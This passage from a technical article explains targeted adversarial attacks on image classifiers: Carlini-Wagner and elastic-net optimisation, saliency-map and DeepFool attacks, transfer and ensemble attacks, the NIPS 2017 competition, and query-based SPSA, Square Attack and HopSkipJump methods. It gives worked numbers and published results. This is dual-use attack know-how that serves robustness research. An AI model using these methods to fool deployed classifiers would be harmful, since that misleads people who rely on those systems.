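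In the earlier three-class example, the logits start at 5, 2 and 1, and the target is class 2. After some steps, they might be 3, 4 and 1.

| Logits | Target's lead | f with κ = 0 | f with κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 4, 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1, 6, 1 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

With κ = 0, f is already at its minimum at 3, 4, 1. Only the distance term still has a slope there, so the optimiser moves the image back towards the original until the target barely leads. With κ = 5, f can still fall by 4, so the optimiser keeps raising the target's lead, for example to 1, 6, 1. This raises the target's probability from 71% to about 99%.

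A bigger margin requires a larger change to the image. If the logits changed linearly, the gap between the two classes would have to shift by 3 for κ = 0 and by 8 for κ = 5, so the change to the image would be about 2.7 times as large for κ = 5. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their distance measurements and raised it when they wanted attack images that would also work on a different model. In CleverHans, the margin is part of the definition of success, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. With κ = 5, the image with logits 3, 4, 1 would count as a failure even though the classifier already gives it the target label.

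Carlini and Wagner chose a loss based on logits after comparing seven possible losses on MNIST. With random targets, cross-entropy always succeeded but needed an average L2 change of 4.35, against 3.47 for the logit loss. Three losses built directly on the probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time, although Carlini and Wagner write that cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, did worst.

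Their explanation concerns the constant c, which has to balance distance against loss during the whole search. The target's probability is nearly flat around the original image, so c must be huge for the search to move the image at all. Once the probability starts to rise, it climbs far more steeply, and the same c makes the distance term negligible. For one of the probability losses, the average c was about a million. The logit, by contrast, changes roughly in proportion to the distance moved towards the attack image, so one value of c can work throughout.

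Carlini and Wagner also apply this argument to cross-entropy, but it fits less well. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 when the target's probability is tiny. That would explain why cross-entropy never failed in their test, even though the probability losses often did.

**Keeping the pixels valid.** The attack never works on the pixels directly. It gives each colour value a new variable w_i and sets

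x′_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so x′_i lies between 0 and 1 for any w_i, and the attacker can use any optimiser without clipping. The slope of x′_i with respect to w_i is 2x′_i(1 − x′_i). This is 0.5 for a mid-grey value but only 0.02 for a value of 0.99, so nearly black and nearly white values change little as w_i changes. A value of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w_i, so Carlini and Wagner rescale the values slightly to avoid this.

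The well-known tanh trick has little advantage over ordinary clipping after every step. With the logit loss and random targets, the average change was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with ordinary clipping. Clipping inside the loss did worse, at 4.11, because a value pushed past its limit then has a slope of zero and can get stuck. The argument for tanh is that clipping after every step can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.

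**Choosing c.** Suppose, as in the earlier 224-by-224 example, that the gap of 3 has a slope of size 0.01 for each of 150,528 colour values. The best L2 direction then closes the gap at a rate of 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.88 per unit of distance. At distance d, the attacker's total is

d² + c(3 − 3.88d)

until the gap closes at d ≈ 0.77. The minimum is at d = 1.94c. With c = 0.2, the image therefore stops at 0.39, about halfway, and keeps its old label. It reaches the target once c is about 0.4.

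In a real network, a larger c may lead to a more distant image, because the first steps then depend almost entirely on the loss. This doesn't happen in the straight-line model, where f is flat beyond the boundary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the changes were larger. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. They raise c after a failure and lower it after a success, narrowing the range each time. In 70% of cases, the resulting change was within 5% of the smallest they could find with any value of c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

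For each c, the attack runs Adam, an optimiser that combines momentum with a separate step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent reached equally good images but took longer. The attack can also start from several random points near the original image, in case one search gets stuck.

The search takes a lot of computation. The comparison of losses used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradients for one image and one target. In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) used 9 values with 1,000 steps each. The CleverHans report suggests fixing c to save time, though this makes the distance less accurate.

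An evaluator could instead run a fixed-limit attack at many values of ε and keep the smallest one that works. Chen and colleagues did this on Inception v3 with the iterative L2 attack from CleverHans, allowing up to 10,000 gradients per image. The average change for a random target was 2.36, compared with 0.71 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which used 9,000 gradients. Part of that gap may be because the iterative attack took only ten steps at each ε.

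Changes this small make rounding a problem. In the worked example, the distance of 0.77 works out to about half a step per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale, so saving the image as an ordinary file could erase the change or double it. Carlini and Wagner round every image and, if the attack no longer works, adjust individual values until it does. They count only rounded images in their success rates.

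### What the elastic-net attack changes

An L2 penalty favours spreading a change thinly over the whole picture. Chen and colleagues wanted to concentrate it in fewer places, so they added the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

The loss f is the same, and setting β = 0 gives the Carlini–Wagner problem. The name "elastic net" comes from statistics, where it means a penalty that mixes these two norms.

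The tanh trick does not work well with the new term. When Chen and colleagues tried it on MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the average L1 size only from 22.5 to 22.3. They replaced it with shrinkage-thresholding, which follows each gradient step with a correction to every colour value:

- If the value is within β of the original, it returns to the original exactly.
- Otherwise it moves back towards the original by β, and clipping keeps it between 0 and 1.

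With β = 0.001 and an original value of 0.500, a value that steps to 0.5008 returns to 0.500, while one that steps to 0.503 becomes 0.502. This removes small changes, so only the useful ones build up. With this method, the same increase in β lowered the L1 size on MNIST from 22.6 to 13.6.

From all the successful images along the way, the attack returns the one with either the smallest mixed penalty or the smallest L1 size. On Inception v3 with random targets, every version succeeded on every image:

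| Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 232 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Elastic net, smallest penalty | 69 | 1.56 | 0.24 |
| Elastic net, smallest L1 | 41 | 1.60 | 0.29 |

The last attack cuts the total change by more than 80%, but its largest single change is about 75 steps out of 255, compared with about 8 for Carlini–Wagner. An L∞ limit of 8/255 would rule it out, so which change is smallest depends on the norm used to measure it. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the images as visually indistinguishable from the originals, and they conclude that L2 and L∞ are not enough to judge a network's robustness.

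### Changing as few pixels as possible

The saliency-map attack goes further and counts only how many input values change, a measure known as L0. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed it for chosen labels from the start. For each input value i, the attacker computes two slopes:

a_i = ∂z_t/∂x_i, the effect on the target

b_i = Σ_{j≠t} ∂z_j/∂x_i, the summed effect on all other classes

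The saliency score is a_i · |b_i| if a_i is positive and b_i is negative, and zero otherwise. The attacker increases the value with the highest score, recomputes the slopes, and repeats until the label changes to the target or too many values have changed.

Many values fail one of the two conditions on their own, so the attack scores values in pairs. For example, a value with a = 4 and b = 1 scores 0, and another with a = 1 and b = −3 scores 3. Their sums are a = 5 and b = −2, so the pair scores 10.

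On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues reached the chosen digit in 97.10% of cases by changing an average of 4.02% of the input values, about 32 of 784. Each image took less than a second. The attack searches pairs of input values at every step, and an MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 colour values, which make about 36 billion pairs. Carlini and Wagner put the work at 2³⁶ operations per step, which counts each pair in both orders. They found that the success rate fell dramatically without the search over pairs, so they recorded the attack as failing on every ImageNet image.

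Versions of the attack that use softmax probabilities instead of logits avoid part of this computation. Probabilities always sum to 1, so whatever the target gains the other classes lose, and b_i equals −a_i. The best pair is then the two values with the largest a_i, and the attack doesn't need to search 36 billion combinations. The logit version has no such shortcut. It also gives every rival class equal weight in b_i, a weakness that ought to get worse with 1,000 classes. As Carlini and Wagner point out, the attack will pass over a pixel that raises the target by 10 if it also raises a very unlikely class by 15.

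Their own L0 attack works in the opposite direction. It starts by allowing every pixel to change, runs the L2 attack, and then freezes the pixel whose change contributed least. It repeats this until the L2 attack can no longer reach the target. The L0 attack was slow on ImageNet but always succeeded, changing an average of 410 of the 89,401 pixels for a random target.

### Why DeepFool cannot take a target

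DeepFool looks for the nearest point at which the label changes to anything else. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from a classifier whose scores are exact straight-line functions of the image. There, the boundary between the current class y and another class k is a flat surface, and its distance from the image is

|z_k − z_y| / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_y‖₂

The attacker computes this distance for every k and moves straight to the nearest boundary. A real network's boundaries are curved, so the attacker recomputes the slopes at the new point and moves again until the label changes. Finally, the attacker extends the perturbation by 2% to move the image across the boundary.

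With logits of 5, 2 and 1, class 2 trails class 1 by 3 and class 3 trails it by 4. If the gradient differences have lengths of 3 and 8, the boundaries are at distances of 1.0 and 0.5. DeepFool therefore moves the input toward class 3, even though class 2 has the higher logit.

This calculation chooses k afresh at every step, and the search stops at the first new label, whatever it is, so the attacker cannot specify a target. Setting k = t would not be enough, because crossing the boundary between y and t only means that the target has overtaken the original label. With 1,000 classes, a third label may well score higher than both at that point. The attacker would also need a different stopping rule and a way to handle the other 998 labels, which the logit loss already provides.

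On ImageNet, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps and took under a second per image on a modest graphics card. The average change was 0.19% of the image's own L2 norm for GoogLeNet and 0.27% for CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. But its changes are not the smallest possible. On Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner measured an average L2 change of 0.91 for DeepFool, while their own attack needed only 0.32 to produce a wrong label.

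### What does a chosen label cost?

Carlini and Wagner measured this on Inception v3 under two other norms besides L2:

| Measure | Any wrong label | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed (L0) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Reaching a random target requires changing about 9 times as many pixels as an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, and reaching the hardest target requires about 108 times as many. In L2 distance, the factors are about 3 and 7. The larger factors for pixel count would make sense if the attack changes the most effective pixels first, so that each further pixel achieves less. In L∞ the factors are only 1.5 and 2.5, but these are probably too low. The untargeted attack's change of 0.004 is one step out of 255, the smallest an image file can hold, so it could not have been smaller.

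Chen and colleagues repeated the L2 measurement with the same attack and the same network, using 100 images and nine random targets for each. They found averages of 0.51 for the easiest target, 0.71 for a random one and 0.97 for the hardest. Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 targets per image, so their averages for the easiest and hardest targets should be further apart. The average for a random target measures the same thing in both papers, but Chen and colleagues' figure is about a quarter lower than Carlini and Wagner's 0.96. The two teams used different images and may have used different search settings, so a difference of that size between two papers is weak evidence about their classifiers.

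The choice of attack can affect the size of the change as much as the choice of label does. DeepFool needed a change of 0.91 when any wrong label was acceptable, almost the same as the 0.96 that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to reach a random target.

### Does the cost shrink in larger images?

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that the relative increase in the change needed to reach a chosen label, rather than any wrong label, should shrink to zero as images get larger. They treat an image as a point in a cube with n dimensions, one for each colour value. When n is large, nearly all the cube's volume lies close to any region that is not too small, an effect known as concentration of measure. If each label covers a reasonable share of the cube, nearly every point is therefore close to every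 label.

Their theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The images of each class are spread out, so that their probability density never exceeds some finite bound U.
- Each label's region fills at least a fraction V₀ of the cube, and V₀ does not shrink as n grows.

Let γ be a mean squared change (the squared L2 distance divided by n). The theorem guarantees that at least a share 1 − U·exp(−πnγ) of a class's images either already have the target label or can reach it with a mean squared change that approaches γ as n grows. Targeting requires an extra L2 distance of about √(ln(1/V₀)/π), which does not depend on n. The total distance for a fixed γ grows with √n, so the extra distance becomes negligible as n grows.

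The extra distance is substantial at ImageNet's size. Even if 1,000 labels shared the cube equally, V₀ would be 1/1,000 and the extra distance about 1.5, more than the entire change of 0.96 that Carlini and Wagner measured for a random target.

The assumptions are also doubtful, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues themselves partly show. They estimated how much of the cube real classes occupy and found that the share shrinks at least exponentially with n, so U must grow just as fast. For their 96-by-96-pixel photographs of vegetable seeds, the guarantee is informative only for γ above about 0.93, which is close to turning a black image white. The changes they measured were mostly between 0.000001 and 0.0001. They defend the assumption about V₀ by arguing that an accurate classifier must give each class a fair share of the space, but most of the cube is meaningless noise, and accuracy on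 photographs does not determine how a classifier divides up noise.

The experiments are more useful than the theorem. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took three sets of images, shrank them to four resolutions and trained separate classifiers at each one. They ran a version of PGD with tiny steps and effectively no limit, stopped it as soon as it succeeded, and recorded the change needed to reach 90% success. They report mean squared changes, so a square root is needed to compare the ratios with L2 distances. For the most robust classifier at each resolution, a target cost this many times the L2 distance of an untargeted attack, averaged over targets:

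| Images | Labels | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 15 | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Food | 30 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| AI-generated images, by generator | 10 | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.97 |

For the hardest target, the ratios ranged from about 1.7 to 2.5.

The food images give the cleanest evidence, because the most robust classifier had the same design and defence at all four resolutions. For these images, the size of the change needed falls slowly but steadily as resolution increases. For the AI-generated images, it rises again at the highest resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this rise to numerical noise in very small changes, but they also used a different classifier at that resolution, which shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels.

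They also conclude that both kinds of attack get easier as images grow. This is true of the change per colour value. For the seeds, the mean squared change in the untargeted attack fell to about a fifteenth between the smallest and largest images. But the ordinary L2 distance, which is the square root of that mean times the number of colour values, rose from about 2.9 to 4.6.

All of these datasets have far fewer than 1,000 labels, and this probably matters more than resolution. Carlini and Wagner's factor of 3 for a random target, on images of 299 by 299 pixels, is well above the 1.5 to 1.7 in the table at 256 by 256. With 1,000 labels, some wrong label is likely to be very close, such as another breed of dog, so an untargeted attack needs only a small change, while a random target is no closer than before. The measurements by Chen and colleagues support this explanation, because they come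 from ImageNet but offer only nine wrong labels per image. A random target there needed a change 1.4 times as large as the easiest of the nine did, and the hardest needed one 1.9 times as large, close to the ratios for the datasets with few labels.

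## Can a chosen label be reached without the model's gradients?

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can still try for a chosen label in two ways. They can create the image using another model whose gradients are available, or send the unseen model many slightly different images and use its outputs to work out how to change the picture. The first method, called transfer, requires no prior queries to the unseen model, but a chosen label carries over between models far less often than a misclassification does.

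### Why mistakes transfer more easily than labels

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran the first large test on ImageNet in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They used five networks (three ResNets of different depths, GoogLeNet and VGG-16) and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. They hand-picked a target label for each photograph that had little to do with the true one, then built attack images on one network and tested them on the other four.

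Untargeted images transferred well, with other networks labelling only 5% to 39% of them correctly, depending on the pair. Targeted images always got their target label on the network they were made on, but only 0% to 4% of the time on others. Larger changes to the images did not help, and the rate never passed 10% even when the target only had to be among a network's top five predictions.

The changes were already large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, which is more than any attack with an L∞ limit of 16 can produce. When the changes were below 2 steps, even the untargeted images transferred poorly.

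To see why, Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the labels that each network assigns in a flat slice of image space around it. The region with the correct label had a similar shape in all five networks, so an image outside that region in one network is usually outside it in the others. Beyond that region, the maps differed, even among the three ResNets. An untargeted attack can transfer by crossing the shared border, but a targeted attack transfers only if the region for the target label, such as guacamole, lies in the same place in both networks. Each slice also contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, so most target labels did not appear in it.

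*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) treats the easiest label to reach as the target of an untargeted attack. That label can change from one network to the next without harming the attacker, who didn't choose a particular label.

Liu and colleagues found that, for most images, the gradients of two different networks were almost perpendicular. To a linear approximation, a step along one network's gradient therefore barely changes the other network's loss.

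### Attacking several models at once

If an image gets the target label from several different networks, it is more likely to get it from another. Liu and colleagues therefore averaged the target's probability over four networks and minimised

−log( ¼ Σ_k p_t^(k)(x′) )

where p_t^(k) is the probability that network k gives the target. They left out each of the five networks in turn and tested the images on it.

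| Network left out | Target label, best single-network attack | Target label, attack on the other four | Target label on the four attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% | 70–97% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 69–98% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% | 77–99% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 63–78% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 83–99% |

This was the first time a sizeable share of chosen labels had transferred on ImageNet. The results on the three ResNets overstate how well the method works, though, because each had two close relatives among the networks under attack. GoogLeNet had none, so its 11% is probably a better guide to the method's success on an unfamiliar model. The changes were also larger than before, at about 30 steps.

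The last column shows that the attack often failed to produce the target label even on networks it had full access to. If three networks give the target a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it almost none, the average is 0.74 and the loss is only 0.30. Because softmax is nearly flat at probabilities near zero, the gradient does little to raise the fourth network's probability. Averaging the logits avoids this because a change in any network's logit has the same effect on the average, however low that network's probability is.

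Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. Clarifai gave labels close to the target to 18% of the targeted images built on four networks, compared with 2% of those built on VGG-16 alone. Liu and colleagues judged which labels were close, because the service used different labels. For example, Clarifai gave the labels "cherry", "branch" and "fruit" to an image of a dog sled whose target was "rosehip".

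### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain ran a contest on this problem at NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* describes its three tracks: untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. In the targeted track, each team submitted a program that received images with a target label for each. The program had to alter the images so that the entries in the defence track, classifiers it had never seen and could not query, would output those labels.

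The organisers used new photographs so that nobody could have tuned an entry to them. Teams worked with 1,000 development images, and the final round used another 5,000 secret images. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew a limit ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 on the 0-to-255 scale and clipped any image that exceeded it. A program had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per image. *CAAD 2018* (2018) lists the hardware as a single Nvidia Tesla K80, a graphics card that was already old.

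The CleverHans repository held the competition's development toolkit, which contained the development images, a few sample attacks and defences, and a script that ran every attack against every defence and counted how often each target label came out. One competitor wrote the code published as *pytorch nips2017 adversarial* to run inside this toolkit. Some teams made only modest changes to the samples. *kaggle nips 2017 adversarial attack* came ninth in the targeted track with a modified version of the sample iter_target_class, and based an untargeted entry on CleverHans's basic iterative method.

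An attack a scored one point each time a defence d gave image x_k its target label t_k:

score(a) = 1/(|D| · N) · Σ_d Σ_k [ d(a(x_k, t_k)) = t_k ]

Here N is the number of images, |D| is the number of defences, and the bracket is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise.

The winner among 65 targeted entries scored 0.402, or 211,161 hits in 525,000 attempts. The runner-up scored 0.369, and the organisers' baseline, a 20-step iterative attack, scored 0.200. The best untargeted attack scored 0.782.

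Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks with a momentum attack that ran on several networks at once and averaged their logits. For the targeted track, they rounded the running total of gradients to a whole number and capped it at 2 in either direction, instead of taking its sign, so each update could leave a colour value unchanged or move it by one or two units. They attacked two networks for 40 steps when the limit was 4, and five networks for 20 steps when it was larger.

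A score of 40% is probably weak evidence that chosen labels transfer, because it depended heavily on how well a team had guessed which networks the defenders used. Target labels had not transferred in the winners' own tests, so they attacked well-known models in the hope that defenders had built on them. For small limits, they gave their largest weight, two thirds, to the organisers' baseline defence. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that the weights of that network became public after the first round, which let competitors attack it with full access. Every targeted entry also failed to hit any targets on at least one defence.

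### More steps and a simpler loss

Zhao, Liu and Larson argued in *On Success and Simplicity* (2020) that targeted transfer had looked harder than it was because researchers stopped their attacks too early. Untargeted attacks converge within a few steps, and most researchers had run targeted attacks for the same number. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) summarises their result that even the basic iterative method achieves high targeted success if it runs for enough steps and is combined with simple techniques that improve transfer.

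Those aids matter as much as the number of steps. Liu and colleagues ran 100 steps, until their loss had stopped falling, but images made using a single network still reached the chosen label only 0% to 4% of the time. One common aid is to resize and pad the image at random before computing each gradient. Like expectation over transformation, this favours changes that work on many versions of the picture and so are less likely to depend on the quirks of one network.

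Zhao and colleagues also replaced cross-entropy with a very simple loss:

L(x′, t) = −z_t(x′)

Unlike the Carlini–Wagner loss, this plain logit loss leaves out the other labels' logits and keeps raising the target's logit until the attack ends.

Once the attack succeeds on the attacker's own network, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target's logit shrinks towards zero. This slope is p_t − 1, where p_t is the probability the network assigns to the target. With a single rival class, it is about −0.007 when the target's logit leads by 5, and −0.00005 when it leads by 10. Small slopes do no harm at first, because a sign step ignores the size of the gradient. But at a lead of 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds p_t to exactly 1 and the slope to zero. The plain logit loss keeps a slope of −1 at any lead, so the attack can keep raising the target's logit. The attacker's own network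 doesn't need the extra lead to be fooled, but with it the target can lose some ground on a network that responds less strongly to the image and still rank first.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) measured the effect of running the attack for more steps, using this loss with momentum and two other aids to transfer. For one pair of networks, the targeted success rate was 31.4% after 20 steps, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. For another pair, it rose only from 2.3% to 7.5%. More steps help a great deal, but they do not make up for a badly matched pair. The competition's limit of five seconds per image may have hidden some of the benefit of more steps, since the winners ran no more than 40.

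The plain loss falls even when all logits rise equally, which doesn't increase the target's lead over the other labels. *Logit Margin Matters* therefore treats that lead as what decides whether a target transfers. The loss also has no lower bound, and *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) found that this makes it awkward to combine with a second objective, because the logit term eventually outweighs the other term.

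### The best results so far

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They used the competition's 1,000 development images, which have become the standard test set. For targeted attacks, they set ε to 16/255, ran 300 steps and built most of the images on ResNet-50. The table gives the share of images that each of five other classifiers assigned to the target label. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, while VGG-16 and Inception v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50.

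| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit loss | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| Clean feature mixup | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 0.2% |
| Everywhere | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 0.2% |
| M3D | 89.2% | 59.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% | 0.2% |
| L2T | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 0.2% |

Clean feature mixup blends the network's internal response to the attack image with its responses to ordinary photographs, so that the attack cannot rely on a delicate pattern. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) tries to plant the target in many small regions of the picture, since another network may rely on a different part. M3D trains a separate network to generate the changes. L2T transforms the image before computing each gradient and did best overall, reaching 93.6% on another transformer, Visformer. Wang and colleagues describe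 Everywhere as the leading attack of its type, but L2T, which they class as an untargeted method, scores well above it in their own results.

This benchmark's figures for the plain logit loss are probably too low. The loss reached the target on only 57.2% of images on ResNet-50 itself, where the attacker has full access and most other attacks come close to 100%. This suggests a weak set-up, which would help explain why *Logit Margin Matters* got much higher rates from the same loss.

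Between undefended networks, the best method now transfers a chosen label most of the time. Against the adversarially trained classifier, targeted transfer is still close to zero. The one exception in the benchmark is an attack called OPS, listed at 45.2%, but this is probably an untargeted result in the wrong table, because OPS reached only 13% to 34% on undefended networks other than the one used to craft the attack, and untargeted attacks in the same benchmark typically score between 40% and 50% on the adversarially trained classifier.

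Attacking several networks does not guarantee that the images will transfer to a network with a different design. When Wang and colleagues ran the original ensemble method on convolutional networks, each of four transformers gave the images the target label less than 1% of the time. In the 2016 test, the held-out networks were all convolutional, and the changes to the images were about twice as large as this limit allows.

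*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) drops the limit ε. It uses an image generator to add a second, less prominent object to the background and lets the attack alter that object too. The label transfers better the more the object resembles the target, and best when the object is the target. But the label is then hardly a mistake, since the image contains the target. The paper's theorem has the same problem. It guarantees a transfer rate of at least 1 − 2κ/γ², where κ bounds how far real classifiers differ, on average, from an ideal one, and γ is the target's lead in the ideal classifier. The guarantee requires γ to be positive, so the ideal classifier would also choose the target label.

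Researchers have also applied such attacks to vision-language models, which process images and text together. Wang and colleagues attribute transfer between these models to the similar way they learn to match images with captions. They give no success rates for this transfer, and they took measurements only on image classifiers.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

If the unseen model returns its probabilities, the attacker can compute the loss for the target label on any image, but can't compute the gradient directly. The obvious way to estimate it is to raise each colour value slightly, one at a time, and measure how the loss changes. For Inception v3, a single gradient would take 268,204 queries, one for the image itself and one for each colour value, so a 20-step attack would take more than five million.

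Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, changes all the colour values at once. The attacker draws a random direction u, in which each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and queries the model a small distance μ to either side of the image. With g for the unknown gradient,

L(x + μu) − L(x − μu) ≈ 2μ Σ_j g_j u_j

Dividing by 2μ and multiplying by u_i gives an estimate of the slope for colour value i:

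ĝ_i = u_i Σ_j g_j u_j = g_i + Σ_{j≠i} g_j u_i u_j

The first term is the slope, because u_i² is always 1. In the second, u_i u_j is +1 as often as −1, so the sum averages to zero. The estimate is therefore right on average, although any single estimate may be far off.

Take an image with just two colour values, whose slopes are 3 and −1. The four possible directions give these estimates:

| Direction u | Σ_j g_j u_j | Estimate |
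|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 2 | (2, 2) |
| (+1, −1) | 4 | (4, −4) |
| (−1, +1) | −4 | (4, −4) |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | (2, 2) |

None of them is correct, but their average is exactly (3, −1).

Natural evolution strategies (NES) instead consider how the average loss over a cloud of noisy copies changes when the centre of the cloud moves. This leads to the same kind of estimate, except that the entries of u come from a normal distribution. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) give a one-sided version that compares L(x + μu) with L(x), so it needs only one new query per direction.

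Using fewer queries makes the gradient estimate noisy. With 50 random directions for 268,203 colour values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(50/268,203), or 0.014. A step based on the estimate therefore lowers the loss by only about a seventieth as much as a step of the same L2 length based on the true gradient. But each estimate takes 100 queries, compared with 268,204 for the exact method, so the attacker can take many such steps.

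CleverHans includes SPSA, and the user sets the step size, the number of steps and μ. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* recommends SPSA for models whose gradients do not exist or point in useless directions, so it can also be used to check for gradient masking.

Other attacks that use scores don't estimate the gradient. Square Attack recolours a randomly placed square and keeps the change if the loss improves. SimBA does the same with small steps along a fixed set of patterns.

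### When the model returns only a label

Attacks that rely on the model's scores fail if those scores are false. Dashtbani and colleagues propose a defence that multiplies all the logits by a random positive number before each answer. This preserves the order of the logits, and therefore the label, but an attacker can no longer compare two answers to tell whether the image has moved closer to the chosen label. They point out that the defence has no effect on attacks that use only the label.

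HopSkipJump is one of these. It turns the problem round by starting from an image that already has the target label and moving it towards the original. To make a cat look like guacamole to the classifier, the attacker would proceed as follows:

1. Start with a photograph of guacamole and blend it with the cat in varying proportions. A binary search finds the point where the label "guacamole" is about to disappear. Ten queries narrow this down to a thousandth of the distance.
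2. From that point, send n copies, each with a small random change u_b. Record φ_b = +1 if the label is still guacamole and −1 if it is not.
3. Average the products φ_b u_b. The changes that kept the label count positively and the others negatively, so the average points roughly straight into the guacamole region.
4. Take a step in that direction, then search again along the line to the cat. The new border point is usually closer to the cat than the old one.

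The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queries run out. The model assigns the target label to the image throughout, though not always to the test copies, so further queries only reduce the image's distance from the original. A success rate for HopSkipJump therefore means little without both a distance limit and a number of queries.

The untargeted version of the attack can start from random noise, as long as the classifier gives the noise any wrong label. The targeted version has to start from a picture that already gets the target label, such as guacamole. That picture is usually far from the original image, and the attack must move it closer while keeping the label. Each query also shows only whether the label is still guacamole, whereas a score would show how much the image had improved.

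### How many queries does it take?

Dashtbani and colleagues say the strongest attacks that use scores need dozens of queries, while those that use only labels need thousands. The lower figure applies to untargeted attacks on classifiers that are easy to fool. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) ran Square Attack and SimBA on 100 ImageNet photographs with ε = 8/255. Square Attack usually needed fewer than 100 queries on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. On ResNet-50, Square Attack with cross-entropy loss needed a median of 335 queries and failed on 15% of images within the limit of 15,000. SimBA fooled ResNet-50 on only 43% of images in 10,000 steps, at about one and a half queries per step.

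A chosen label is much harder to reach than just any wrong label. When Tariolle and Yger aimed at a random wrong label on ResNet-50, the share of images that lost their correct label dropped from 43% to 14% for SimBA and from 81% to 53% for Square Attack. They counted any wrong label as a success. An image must lose its correct label to receive the target label, so the targeted success rate within the same budget was at most 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack.

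Their main finding is that an untargeted attacker can save queries by aiming at the right target label. An attack that only lowers the probability of the correct label tends to raise first one wrong label and then another. They run the attack untargeted for a few steps, find the most probable wrong label, and aim at that label from then on. With this change, SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 43% to 70%, and Square Attack's from 81% to 94%. Averaged over five classifiers, with failures counted at the full budget, Square Attack used about 30% fewer queries and SimBA took about 5% fewer steps.

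The timing of the switch to a fixed target hardly matters. Switching after 5 steps worked about as well as switching after 500, and targeting the runner-up label on the unaltered photograph from the start worked nearly as well. The wrong label that leads early in the attack also seems to be close to the best target. Tariolle and Yger compared it with an "oracle" target, the label that the same untargeted attack eventually reaches if left to run. The table gives their results for Square Attack on ResNet-50 with up to 15,000 queries, where the medians cover only successful attacks.

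| Loss and aim | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | 85.0% | 335 |
| Cross-entropy, early commitment | 98.0% | 756 |
| Cross-entropy, oracle target | 99.0% | 640 |
| Difference between logits, untargeted | 98.7% | 366 |

The median rises with early commitment because the attack now also succeeds on hard images, which take longer. The last row shows that early commitment has limited value. Square Attack normally uses the difference between the correct label's logit and the highest wrong label's logit, so it already pushes the image toward the leading wrong label at every step. Tariolle and Yger switched it to cross-entropy to isolate the effect of committing. Early commitment is therefore mainly useful for attacks such as SimBA that use only the correct label's probability.

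It made no significant difference on two adversarially trained ResNets. For most images, the attack either succeeded in under 100 steps or failed completely, so better targeting could help with only a few.

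## How is a targeted ImageNet attack generated with CleverHans?

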